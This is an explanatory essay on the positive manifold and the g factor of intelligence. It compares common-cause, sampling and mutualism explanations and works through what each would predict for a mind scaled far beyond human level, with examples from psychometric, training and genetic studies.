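# What the explanations of correlated mental abilities predict for a mind far beyond human level

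## The positive manifold and the explanations offered for it

The positive manifold is the finding that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across people. Someone who knows more words than average will probably also do better than average at arithmetic, at finding the rule in a series of shapes and at repeating digits backwards. Psychologists have known of the pattern since 1904 and few doubt it, but they disagree about its cause. Some hold that one underlying property raises or lowers every ability. Others think that different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller mental components, or that abilities strengthen one another during development. These accounts can fit the same human test scores, but they may make different predictions about a mind far beyond the human range.

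### Correlation and Spearman's table

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together across a group. Suppose five pupils score 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 on a vocabulary test and, in the same order, 19, 18, 20, 22 and 21 on an arithmetic test. Subtracting the average from each score leaves vocabulary deviations (x) of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and arithmetic deviations (y) of −1, −2, 0, 2 and 1. The correlation, written r, multiplies each pupil's two deviations, adds up the results and divides by a term that puts the answer on a fixed scale:

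r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²) = 8 / √(10 × 10) = 0.8

The scale runs from −1, where the best on one test are the worst on the other, through 0, where the scores have no linear relation, to 1. Squaring r gives the share of the variance (the standard measure of how much people differ) in one test that the other predicts, here 64%. The formula uses only deviations from the average, so r would still be 0.8 if every pupil gained 100 points in arithmetic. A correlation therefore shows how people differ from one another but not how high any of them scores.

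The English psychologist Charles Spearman used this formula on ranks instead of raw scores. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared children's school standing with their ability to tell apart two nearly equal tones, weights or shades. He worked at a village school in Berkshire and at a preparatory school that trained boys mainly for Harrow. His best-known table comes from the preparatory school:

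| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch discrimination | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, and some are surprising. For example, the boys' pitch discrimination correlated more strongly with their performance in Latin and Greek than with their musical talent. The sample was tiny, though. The main results rest on the 22 boys who took music lessons, and when Spearman included the other eleven, the correlation between pitch discrimination and classics fell from 0.66 to 0.60.

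Measurement error lowers correlations, so Spearman tried to work out what the figures would be with perfect tests. At the village school, ratings of intelligence correlated with the sensory tests at only 0.38 on average, but the ratings correlated with each other at just 0.55, and the sensory tests with each other at 0.25. Dividing 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25) gave a corrected value of about 1. He concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate wholly because they share some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", and he left open what that function was. The correction is fragile, because if the sensory tests had correlated with each other at 0.35, which is well within the uncertainty for 24 children, the corrected value would have been 0.87.

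The finding that all the correlations are positive has held up better than the perfect correlation. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports a recent case from outside the usual Western samples, in which 217 Ecuadorian adults took 11 tests and all 55 pairwise correlations were positive. Positive correlations can still be weak. In one Scottish sample that took a standard Wechsler intelligence battery, the correlations ranged from 0.14, between repeating digits and assembling objects, to 0.72, between vocabulary and general information.

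### Factor analysis and loadings

Factor analysis is a method for finding a few unobserved scores, or factors, that would reproduce a table of correlations. In the simplest version, each person has a score on a single factor, and each test has a loading, which is the test's correlation with that score. If the factor is all that two tests have in common, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings.

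A single factor accounts for most of the pattern in Spearman's table of correlations. A one-factor analysis gives loadings of about 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music. Multiplying two subjects' loadings gives their predicted correlation. For French and music this is 0.88 × 0.65, or 0.57, which matches the observed figure. The six loadings reproduce all fifteen correlations in the table to within about 0.06.

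The factor that emerges from a broad set of tests is the g factor, the single number per person that best summarises the positive manifold. An overall IQ score is a close approximation to it. A test's squared loading is the share of its variance associated with g, and the average of the squared loadings is the share for the whole battery. This average is about 63% for Spearman's six measures and usually lower for larger and more varied batteries. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical range of 40 to 60%.

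The figure is similar across cultures. In *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) gathered 97 samples with 52,340 people in all. The analysis produced a single factor directly in 71 samples. In 23 of the other 26, it first produced several correlated factors, which a second step reduced to one. The first factor accounted for 45.9% of the variance on average, which corresponds to a typical loading of about 0.68. More than half of the variance on an ordinary test therefore comes from narrower abilities, practice and measurement error rather than from g.

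The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, pointed out in its account of the study that finding a general factor in every sample does not prove that it is the same factor each time. There is some evidence that the factors are at least similar. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites work in which g factors from independently built test batteries correlated above 0.95, so people who ranked high on one also ranked high on the other.

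### Broad and narrow abilities

A single factor never explains all the correlations among mental tests. Spearman found the first exception in his own data when he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones. After correction for error, what the Latin pair had in common overlapped only 74% with what the French pair had in common, and the rest was specific to one language or the other. Later researchers found many such clusters. For example, vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more with each other than either does with mentally rotating shapes.

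Psychologists now arrange these clusters in a hierarchy. The American psychologist John Carroll drew up the most influential version in 1993, and *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* describes it as a synthesis of hundreds of published data sets. It has the g factor at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow ones at the bottom. The current form, set out in *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*, has about eight broad abilities: acquired knowledge, fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge), working memory, learning efficiency, fluency of recall, visual processing, auditory processing and processing speed. The bottom level has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as deduction or knowledge of words.

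This scheme is called the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, although the three men disagreed about the g factor. McGrew, who worked with both Carroll and John Horn, recalls in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023) that a test developer brokered the joint label in 1999 for practical reasons. Horn thought g was a statistical abstraction with no mechanism in the brain behind it. Raymond Cattell preferred several general capacities to one. Carroll believed that g probably had some biological basis, but conceded that it might be a "mathematical artifact".

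### The g factor as a summary and as a cause

Horn and Carroll could accept the same correlations and still disagree, because a factor can be either a common cause of the correlated measurements or only a summary of them. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. Readings from several thermometers in different places will correlate, and factor analysis will extract one factor, temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also condenses many correlated figures into one, but it is calculated from companies' results and does not cause them.

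Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that explains why tests correlate. Almost everyone accepts the first in some form, but finding a g factor in a factor analysis does not establish the second. Any table of wholly positive correlations yields a general factor on which every test loads positively, whatever produced the correlations. The fact that g predicts school results, job performance, income and length of life does not settle the matter either, because a good index of test performance could predict them without measuring a single capacity.

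### What might produce the correlations

The common-cause explanation says that abilities correlate because one underlying property raises or lowers all of them. Spearman later described this property as a kind of mental energy. His successors have looked for something easier to measure. Conway and colleagues list processing speed, working memory capacity, control of attention and the functioning of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Others have proposed a network linking the parietal and frontal regions of the brain. Van der Maas and colleagues stress that none of the candidates has won general acceptance in a century of research.

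Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman's, showed in 1916 that the correlations do not require a common cause. In his sampling explanation, the mind contains many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and each task draws on some of them. Two tests correlate because they share bonds, even if no bond is used in every test. Thomson never specified what the bonds were in psychological terms, which made the idea hard to use.

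Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016 to try to repair that problem, drawing on research into working memory. The theory centers on control processes that keep attention on the goal and shut out distraction. Many different tests need these processes, while verbal or spatial processes matter mainly for verbal or spatial tests. A failure of control can spoil an answer however strong the person's verbal or spatial processes are, so a few shared processes limit performance on most tasks, though no single process is involved in every item. Conway and colleagues admit that the theory has so far treated the control system as a black box.

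Mutualism instead explains the correlations by how abilities grow. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006) introduced the idea, using equations from ecology, where species can help one another thrive. In the model, each ability grows partly on its own and partly with help from the others. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. Abilities that start out unrelated become correlated, even though no single source accounts for the differences between people.

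Some longitudinal evidence favours this. In a sample of 785 people aged 14 to 25, *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* found that people with larger vocabularies later gained more in reasoning, and that better reasoners later gained more in vocabulary. But such effects are hard to establish. After a study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren reported that associative learning and reasoning similarly helped each other, a reanalysis, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, disputed the conclusion.

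These explanations are compatible. Van der Maas and colleagues think all of them may play a part, and propose a model that combines overlap, mutual help and central processes.

### From human correlations to minds beyond the human range

Forecasters often assume that a machine far more capable than people would be better at everything. The term "superintelligence" reflects this assumption. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 paper critical of the usage, describes the term as a label for systems that exceed human intelligence in practically all domains. Krakauer points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to correlations between abilities, not simply to the number of abilities. A single machine with high scores on every test has many abilities, but showing that they are correlated requires scores from a population of machines.

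Even so, people cite the human correlations in support of the forecast. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued for treating intelligence as fairly unified, in machines as well as people, and cited the correlation of 0.72 between the mathematical and verbal sections of the SAT, the American college entrance test. A reply, *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq*, objects that the g factor exists largely because nearly all humans have the same architecture, with working vision, long-term memory and language. An AI system can have some of these parts and lack others. One commenter answered that the raw amount of computation might do for AI systems roughly what g does for people. The SAT correlation cannot settle this disagreement, because the disagreement is about why scores correlate.

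The online essay *general intelligence* counts the g factor as some evidence that a general capacity exists, but gives much more weight to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Humans outdo chimpanzees at mathematics, shipbuilding and a great many other learned skills, with brains only about three times as large. A comparison between species is closer to the question of a mind far beyond human level than a comparison among schoolboys. But it leaves the cause just as open, since the essay allows that the human advantage may come from an unknown number of new algorithms, improvements to old ones and extra resources.

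Whether the positive manifold supports the forecast therefore depends on what causes it. If a single property contributes to every ability, there is some reason to expect that a mind with far more of it would be better across the board. If the correlations come from elements that abilities share, the forecast depends on which elements the more capable mind gains. If they arise because abilities improve one another, it depends on whether this continues beyond the levels that any human has reached.

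## Stating what is scaled and what counts as joint growth

A table of correlations between human abilities cannot by itself show whether every ability would rise in a mind far beyond the human range. It leaves out the level of each ability and describes differences between people rather than changes within one mind. Several rival causes would produce the same table, and the scores behind it have no natural unit. A prediction requires a model of what produces the correlations and a definite statement of what increases in that model.

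### Correlations and levels

A correlation does not change when every score on a test rises by the same number of points or is multiplied by the same positive number. The version of the formula in Parabola (2024), a mathematics magazine, divides by the standard deviation of each set of scores (the square root of its variance), which cancels the multiplier.

The five pupils' vocabulary and arithmetic scores in the earlier example correlated at 0.8. Doubling the gaps between their arithmetic scores raises Σxy from 8 to 16 and the divisor from 10 to 20, so r stays at 0.8. If a new timetable added 100 points to every vocabulary score and took 10 off every arithmetic score, the correlation would still be 0.8, although every pupil would have become worse at arithmetic. A positive correlation can therefore hold whether all abilities rise, one rises far more than the rest, or one falls as another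 rises.

The formula also works only if people differ. No correlation could be calculated for a thousand identical copies of one mind, however able, because every deviation from the average would be zero.

### Differences between people and changes in one person

The factors that make people differ from one another may not be the ones that make one person change. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, give the example of genetic variants, which differ between people but stay the same within a person. The weather, by contrast, could affect someone's performance from day to day but hardly explains differences among people who live in the same town. Correlations between people and correlations within a person can even have opposite signs. On a given day a person may put effort into one task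 at the expense of another, so that one score rises as the other falls, and still improve at both over several months.

To see how far the two patterns differ, the researchers had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 do nine computer tasks in about 100 daily sessions each over roughly six months. Three tasks measured perceptual speed, such as deciding whether two strings of digits were identical. Three measured episodic memory, such as recalling a list of words in order, and three measured working memory, such as keeping four numbers in mind while adding to and subtracting from them. The researchers calculated a separate table of correlations for each participant from that person's ups and downs over the sessions. They compared these tables with between-person correlations from tests the whole group took before the daily sessions began.

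Their measure of the gap was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the information lost when one table stands in for another, which is zero for identical tables. If everyone's daily scores had followed the between-person pattern, chance alone would have produced an average divergence of about 0.85. The actual average was 5.90, and no participant's 95% confidence interval included 0.85. For comparison, the average between-person table diverged by 0.80 from a version with three unrelated abilities and by 11.36 from a version with a single factor. The participants also differed from one another by an average of 6.84.

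The g factor was less prominent within people. On an index of how evenly the nine tasks load on the first factor, with a maximum of 3, the between-person tables scored 2.93 and the within-person tables 2.08. The within-person figure fell to 1.06 once the researchers removed gradual trends, which probably came mainly from practice. The loadings of the three abilities on a general factor, calculated from the average tables, give a more mixed picture:

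| Ability | Between people | Within a person | Within a person, trends removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Episodic memory | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Perceptual speed | 0.27 | 0.55 | −0.06 |

Working memory coincided with the general factor in all three cases. Perceptual speed was more closely linked to the general factor within people than between them, but only when the practice trends were left in the data. Individuals varied a good deal around these averages. After removing the trends, Schmiedek and colleagues also used the between-person correlations to predict a person's score on one task from the same day's scores on the other eight. For almost every task, these predictions were no more accurate than guessing the person's own average.

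Practice may have changed what the tasks measured. The speed tasks correlated at 0.58 with an established test of perceptual speed before the daily sessions and at only 0.28 afterwards. But this does not seem to explain the gap between the two kinds of table, because the gap was larger, at 9.77, when the between-person tables came from after the sessions.

Daily fluctuations are a poor stand-in for scaling, though, because someone who is bored or in a bad mood has much the same brain as the day before. The practice trends are closer to scaling, since performance rises over months, and g was more prominent with the trends left in. But the participants practised all nine tasks, so the shared rise does not show that improving at one task would have improved the others. The study is a good reason not to infer how one mind will grow from correlations between people, but it is not evidence that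 abilities would diverge.

### Rival models with the same correlations

Even perfect knowledge of the between-person correlations would not identify their cause. Statistically equivalent models imply exactly the same variances and correlations, so they fit any data set equally well. Nearly equivalent models differ in principle, but the standard measures of fit often favour the wrong one, as van Bork, Epskamp and colleagues (2017) explain in *What is the p-factor of psychopathology?*, a critique of attempts to find a general factor behind mental disorders.

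According to a footnote in *A dynamical model of general intelligence*, when every ability helps every other equally, the mutualism model implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. If the help instead runs in a circle from one ability to the next, no factor model is equivalent.

The sampling explanation has the same problem. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) found that Thomson's model and Spearman's are "statistically indistinguishable", although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) argues that the two are the same model, because any of Thomson's bonds can contribute to any test. On this view, each bond is a small piece of general ability, and Thomson divided g into parts instead of replacing it. This is fair as a description of the correlations, but the models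 allow different changes. A mind could gain new bonds or strengthen only some of them, whereas g is a single quantity that can only go up or down.

Data other than correlations might distinguish a single factor from Thomson's many sampled elements. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), an online notebook, points out that with a single factor, people's expected scores on 16 tests must all lie along one straight line in the space of possible scores. If there are more elements than tests, the expected scores can apparently lie anywhere in that space. Random error would scatter observed scores around the line, so it is unclear whether this would work in practice.

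The most detailed proof of equivalence concerns answers that are simply right or wrong. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, start from a model that physicists devised for magnetism, in which many small magnets point up or down and pairs of them tend to line up. If right answers (+1) and wrong answers (−1) take the place of the magnets, the model describes answers that influence one another directly. In its simplest version, every pair influences each other equally, and the probability of a set of answers depends on exp(a²), where a is proportional to the sum of the answers. A known identity rewrites this term:

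exp(a²) = (1/√π) ∫ exp(2aθ − θ²) dθ

Squaring the sum on the left multiplies each answer by every other answer, and these products represent the answers' mutual influence. On the right, each answer appears only in combination with θ, a new unobserved variable. The answers are independent for any given value of θ, so mathematically θ is their common cause.

Selection is a third way to produce the same probabilities. The answers are unrelated in the whole population, but people with mostly right or mostly wrong answers are more likely to end up in the sample. This selection is unrelated to Thomson's sampling of mental elements, which the proof does not cover. Kruis and Maris conclude that these are three interpretations of one model.

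The interpretations predict different results when someone intervenes. Suppose a teacher corrects one of a pupil's answers. If answers influence one another, the pupil's other answers should improve too. If they only share a common cause, or if selection produced the pattern, the others should stay the same. According to *A dynamical model of general intelligence*, if researchers could measure the elementary processes one by one, the positive correlations would disappear under the sampling explanation but remain under mutualism, because there the processes themselves become correlated during development. Scaling a mind is also an intervention, so models that fit the same test scores can give different forecasts for it.

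### The problem of units

"Twice as able" has no fixed meaning, because mental processes have no natural quantity like the number of animals an ecologist can count. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* uses test scores instead. A score can show that one performance was better than another without showing how much better.

The online essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains the difficulty by comparison with temperature. Celsius is an interval scale, so going from 1 to 2 degrees is the same increase as from 2 to 3. But 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because the zero is arbitrary. Ratios make sense only on a scale with a true zero, such as Kelvin. IQ has no true zero either. By convention the average is 100 and the standard deviation 15, so a score of 150 looks 50% higher than average. If the convention were an average of 0 and a standard deviation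 of 1, the same person would score 3.33, and the ratio to the average would be undefined because the average would be 0.

Sources disagree about whether IQ is even an interval scale. Riot IQ, which sells an intelligence test, accepts that someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as smart as someone with 70, but treats the step from 80 to 90 as equal to the step from 110 to 120. The essay objects that classical IQ tests rank people and then fit the ranks to a bell curve, so the steps are equal only by assumption. This objection is especially serious for a mind beyond the human range, where there are no people to rank. The intervals of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises AI systems' scores on many tests, also depend on modelling assumptions. Similar difficulties affect research on training, and *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* (Haier, 2014) warns about interpreting changes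 between tests taken before and after training.

Suppose a mind goes from answering 90% of questions correctly to answering 99%. Its accuracy has risen by a tenth, its errors have fallen tenfold, and its odds of being right have risen elevenfold, from 9:1 to 99:1. Nothing in the data makes one of these figures the true increase in ability. In games, the odds of winning do form a ratio scale. But on that scale a chess program that never lost to a human would be infinitely better at chess, which, according to the essay, is probably not what people mean by being good at it.

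### Joint growth, divergence and tradeoffs

Joint growth means that all abilities rise when the mind is scaled, though not necessarily by the same amount. Divergence means that some abilities rise much more than others. Both occur if, for example, one ability goes from 10 to 40 and another from 10 to 12. A tradeoff, in which one ability falls because another rises, rules out joint growth. For example, a person's language skills might decline because they neglect languages to master chess.

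Growth is bounded if there is some level that an ability never passes, however far the scaling goes. Otherwise, growth is unbounded, even if it is slow. An ability that gains one point with each doubling of resources will eventually pass any level. One that goes from 50 to 75 to 87.5, halving its distance from 100 each time, will never pass 100.

Some of these judgements depend on the choice of scale. Joint growth and tradeoffs do not, because any scale that keeps performances in the same order shows the same rises and falls. Divergence does, because it compares the sizes of gains in different abilities. A workable convention is to measure each gain in human standard deviations, so that a mind 10 standard deviations above the human average in vocabulary and 2 in arithmetic has diverged. Whether growth is bounded also depends on the scale. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, but the odds of a right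 answer can rise without limit. Anyone who claims that an ability has a limit therefore needs to specify the units, and the top mark on a test is not necessarily a limit on the ability it measures.

### Three changes to a mind

"Scaling" a mind could mean at least three different changes, and each model may respond differently to each of them.

(a) Raising every quantity in which people differ produces a mind with the same design as a human one.

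(b) Raising only what serves one ability tests whether improvement spreads to the others. If the others stay unchanged, a developer could build a mind that was superhuman at one thing and ordinary at the rest.

(c) Scaling could change the structure, by adding parts or strengthening the links between them. Human correlations are least informative about this change because they arise from differences between people. In the standard mutualism model, for example, people differ in the resources behind each ability, but how much one ability helps another is the same for everyone. If that model is right, human test scores would contain no examples of a mind with stronger links.

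### Sixteen abilities that correlate at 0.5

The models are easier to compare using a single example, in which all 120 pairs of 16 abilities correlate at about 0.5. Each explanation can produce this pattern. The figures come from a simulation of 1,000 people in *A dynamical model of general intelligence*. Real correlations are less uniform, but half of the variance in the example is common to all the abilities, which is typical of human test batteries.

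Under the common-cause explanation, each ability has a loading of 0.71 on the common cause, so any two abilities correlate at 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. The rest of each ability comes from a factor that affects only that ability.

Under the sampling explanation, suppose the strengths of 1,000 elements vary independently from person to person. Each task uses a random half of the elements, and a person's score is the total strength of those used. Any two tasks then share about 250 of their 500 elements, so they correlate at about 250/500, or 0.5. If the tasks use different fractions of the elements, p and q, Tredoux gives the expected correlation as √(p × q). This equals √p × √q, where √p and √q act as loadings. When p is one half, the loading is √0.5, or 0.71, as in the common-cause version.

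Under mutualism, each ability has its own resource, which sets the level the ability would reach without help. The resources are unrelated to one another and vary between people, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Every ability also helps every other with a coupling of 0.05. When growth stops, each ability equals its own resource plus 0.05 times the sum of the other 15 abilities. Solving the 16 equations together shows that each ability is proportional to

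its own resource + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 resources

The sum is common to all the abilities, which is why they correlate. If each resource has a variance of 1, this expression has a variance of 2.04, and any two abilities have a covariance of 1.04. Their correlation is 1.04/2.04, or 0.51.

The three changes then take the following form in each model:

| Change | Common cause | Sampling | Mutualism |
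|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Raise everything that differs between people | Raise the common cause, with or without the 16 specific parts | Strengthen all 1,000 elements | Raise all 16 resources |
| (b) Raise only what serves one ability | Raise one specific part | Strengthen the 500 elements that one task uses | Raise one resource |
| (c) Change the structure | Raise the loadings, or add abilities that do not depend on the common cause | Add elements, or let tasks use more of them | Strengthen the couplings, or add abilities |

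Change (b) is less selective under the sampling explanation than under the other two. Each of the 16 tasks uses half of the elements, so almost no element is used by only one task. Strengthening the 500 elements used by one task therefore also strengthens about half of those used by every other task.

All these calculations assume that equations chosen to reproduce human correlations still hold far outside the human range. Nearly everyone falls within three or four standard deviations of the average, and a relationship that is nearly linear within that range could curve outside it.

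## What follows if one common cause raises every ability

The common-cause explanation yields a forecast for a scaled mind by treating each test score as the sum of two parts:

score = loading × g + specific part

Scores and g are both measured in human standard deviations from the average. The specific part includes everything that affects only one test, including measurement error, and is unrelated to g. Someone who is one standard deviation above average in g and average in everything else will score 0.8 standard deviations above average on a test with a loading of 0.8.

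### The three changes in the model

Raising g by 10 standard deviations raises the score on a test with a loading of 0.8 by 8 standard deviations and the score on a test with a loading of 0.4 by 4. Every score rises, because the positive manifold gives every test a positive loading, but the gaps between tests with different loadings widen. Among people, two such tests would correlate at 0.32, and fewer than one person in a thousand would have scores 4 standard deviations apart. In the scaled mind, the difference in loadings alone produces that gap, which keeps growing with g. Nothing in the equation limits the growth or makes one ability fall as another rises. In the example of 16 abilities that all correlate at 0.5, every loading is 0.71, so each ability rises by 7.1 standard deviations and no gaps open between them.

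Change (a), raising everything in which people differ, can include the specific parts as well. Each score has a variance of 1, so a specific part has a standard deviation of √(1 − loading²), which is 0.6 for the first test and 0.92 for the second. The gains are then as follows:

| Change | Loading 0.8 | Loading 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise g by 10 standard deviations | 8 | 4 |
| Raise g and both specific parts by 10 of their own standard deviations | 14 | 13.2 |
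| Raise only the first test's specific part by 10 of its standard deviations | 6 | 0 |

If everything is raised, the two tests end up less than one standard deviation apart, because the test that depends less on g has more specific variation to raise. But these gains are overestimates, since part of the specific variation is measurement error, which no change to a mind could increase.

The last row shows change (b), in which raising a specific part improves one ability and leaves the others unchanged.

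The model makes no prediction about change (c), a change of structure, until someone identifies what g is. The loadings describe how strongly existing human abilities depend on g. We would need to know how g affects those abilities to predict whether a designer could strengthen that dependence or add another ability that shares it.

It is not certain that anyone could raise g directly. If g is only a summary of the abilities, it rises only when they do, and the equation can't be used to forecast anything. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than "just 1 g"?*, argue that people have two general factors, a cause linked to reasoning and a summary linked to acquired knowledge, although the second is weak in their genetic data.

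### Speed, working memory and brain size

Several candidates for the common cause are resources, as computation might be for AI systems. If g depends on a resource, it can keep rising as long as the resource grows, but the returns may diminish. For example, if each doubling of the resource raised g by one standard deviation, a gain of 10 standard deviations would take about 1,000 times as much of the resource, and a gain of 20 would take about a million times as much.

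The oldest of these candidates is processing speed. *Binet's Error* explains that researchers in the 1970s began using tasks so easy that everyone could answer everything correctly, and found that people with higher IQs tended to finish them faster. They compared people to computers that run the same program on faster or slower processors. *A Differential–Developmental Model (DDM)* reports correlations of 0.55 to 0.72, averaging 0.62, between g and a factor drawn from several reaction-time measures. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* reports much weaker links, of 0.17 to 0.36, between general speed and fluid reasoning, and notes that time limits on the reasoning tests may have inflated even these. Reaction speed correlates more strongly with g on more complex tasks, which suggests that g involves handling complexity as well as raw speed.

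A faster processor would help with any task where time is short, but it might not help with much else. A pupil who has time for only 20 of the 30 questions on a test and gets 90% of those right scores 18. Working twice as fast would raise the score to 27. Working ten times as fast would raise it no further, unless the pupil could use the spare time to check answers or try other methods. If g is speed, a scaled-up mind would do more of what it can already do, but it might still fail at problems that its program cannot solve.

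Working memory is easier to test as a cause, because many researchers have tried to increase it. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes a meta-analysis of 87 training studies. Trained participants gained about 0.8 standard deviations more than control groups that did other activities on the tasks they had practised or very similar ones, and about 0.3 more on other working memory tasks. They gained less than 0.1 more on tests of verbal and nonverbal ability, reading and arithmetic. If a rise in g had produced the gain of 0.3, scores on tests with similar g loadings should have risen about as much. The training therefore looks like change (b), in which only the specific parts rise.

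A randomised trial, *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, found even less. Adults aged 18 to 40 trained their working memory or their processing speed online for six weeks. Both groups improved at the tasks they practised, but neither did better than an untrained group on other working memory tasks or on a broad intelligence test. So nobody has yet shown g rising along with working memory or speed. Either could still be the cause of g, since the training may have taught people to do particular tasks without enlarging the underlying capacity.

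The limit would also depend on which aspect of working memory mattered. The number of items a mind can hold has no obvious maximum, but if g reflects how rarely attention lapses, growth would stop once there were no lapses.

Brain size has the most evidence behind it, but its effect is modest. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Other defensible ways of analysing the same data gave figures between 0.10 and 0.37. The correlation was strongest for tests with high loadings on g, as a common cause would predict. But the overall correlation was far below the 0.51 found in the first brain-scan study, and Pietschnig and colleagues think selective reporting has somewhat inflated even their own estimate.

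A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume predicts about 6% of the variance in IQ. Even if the whole correlation were causal, a brain 10 standard deviations larger than average would raise intelligence by only 2.4 standard deviations, and raising intelligence by 10 standard deviations would require a brain about 42 standard deviations larger. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, point out that men and women differ substantially in brain size but very little, if at all, in average intelligence, probably because other features of the brain compensate. Combining several measures of brain structure accounted for up to 18% of the variance in general intelligence in a sample of 73-year-olds. Raising g through the brain would therefore require changing several features at once, and most of the features that matter are still unidentified.

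### Genes that affect many abilities

The common cause could also be a large set of genes, each with a small effect on many abilities. The evidence comes from genetic correlations, which measure how far the genetic differences that raise one trait also raise another. *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits* (de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues, 2021) analysed seven tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study, each taken by between 11,263 and 331,679 people. All 21 genetic correlations between the tests were positive. They averaged 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the correlations between the test scores themselves.

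A single genetic factor, called genetic g, accounted for 58% of the genetic variance on average, but its share was 95% for a task that involves switching between numbers and letters in order and only 9.5% for reaction time. The loadings are the square roots of these shares, 0.98 and 0.31. Raising genetic g by 10 standard deviations would therefore raise the genetic part of performance on the switching task by 9.8 of its own standard deviations, and the genetic part of reaction time performance by 3.1. The low share for reaction time also counts against speed as the common cause, because if speed were the cause, a direct measure of it should have been one of the best indicators of g.

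*Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways* identified 76 genes whose activity appears to affect all seven abilities, and another 62 that affect individual abilities without acting through the general factor. This does not show that the 76 genes make up a single cause. Genes that each influenced a different but overlapping group of abilities could produce the same correlations. So could abilities that help one another grow, because a gene that improved one would indirectly improve the rest. De la Fuente and colleagues accept that their results cannot decide between these possibilities.

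Some genetic effects also seem to pull in opposite directions. In *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*, Procopio, Keser and colleagues (2025) added five language and reading tests to the same seven. Genetic g accounted for 47% of the genetic variance across the twelve tests. When they statistically removed genetic g, the average genetic correlation fell from 0.45 to −0.07, and more than half of the correlations turned negative. The correlation between the switching task and a test of verbal and numerical reasoning fell from 0.75 to −0.62.

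The average correlation is close to zero, as a one-factor model predicts once the factor is removed. But the strongly negative correlations suggest that choosing gene variants for their specific effect on one ability could lower another. The one-factor model rules out this tradeoff because it treats the specific parts of abilities as unrelated. The effects may be small, since only about 15% of the genetic variance in the reasoning test remained after g was removed.

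### Freedom from harmful mutations

People with high g may have less of something harmful rather than more of a resource. The physicist Stephen Hsu makes a version of this argument about genes in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014). He argues that natural selection has probably favoured intelligence for millions of years, which would have made helpful gene variants common and kept harmful ones rare. His data gave this some support, since pairs of people who were both below average in cognitive ability differed from each other at more points in their DNA than pairs who were both above average. This would be expected if low scorers carry more rare variants scattered across the genome.

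Hsu estimated that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence. The estimate is rough because it rests on a signal of about 40 genetic differences per standard deviation of ability, which was smaller than the remaining statistical noise of 50 to 100. In his illustrative model, all 10,000 variants have equal effects, and each has a 10% chance of taking its harmful form. The average person then carries 1,000 harmful variants, with a standard deviation of about √1,000, or 32, so someone with 900 is about three standard deviations above average in intelligence.

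Removing all 1,000 harmful variants would raise ability by a little over 30 standard deviations. The damage account predicts that growth would then stop, because there would be no damage left to repair. This limit could be far above the human range. Further growth would require better variants than any that now exist, or a different design.

### Hsu's extrapolation to people beyond any who have lived

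Hsu's best-known figure is even higher, an IQ of more than 1,000. It rests on a simplified calculation that ignores how common each variant is, so that one standard deviation corresponds to √10,000, or 100, extra favourable variants. The mathematician John von Neumann, at perhaps six standard deviations above average, would have about 600 more than the average person. Someone with the favourable form of all 10,000 would be roughly 100 standard deviations above average. Hsu converted this to an IQ in *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, an article for a general audience in *Nautilus*, but conceded that IQ scores may have no meaning at that level.

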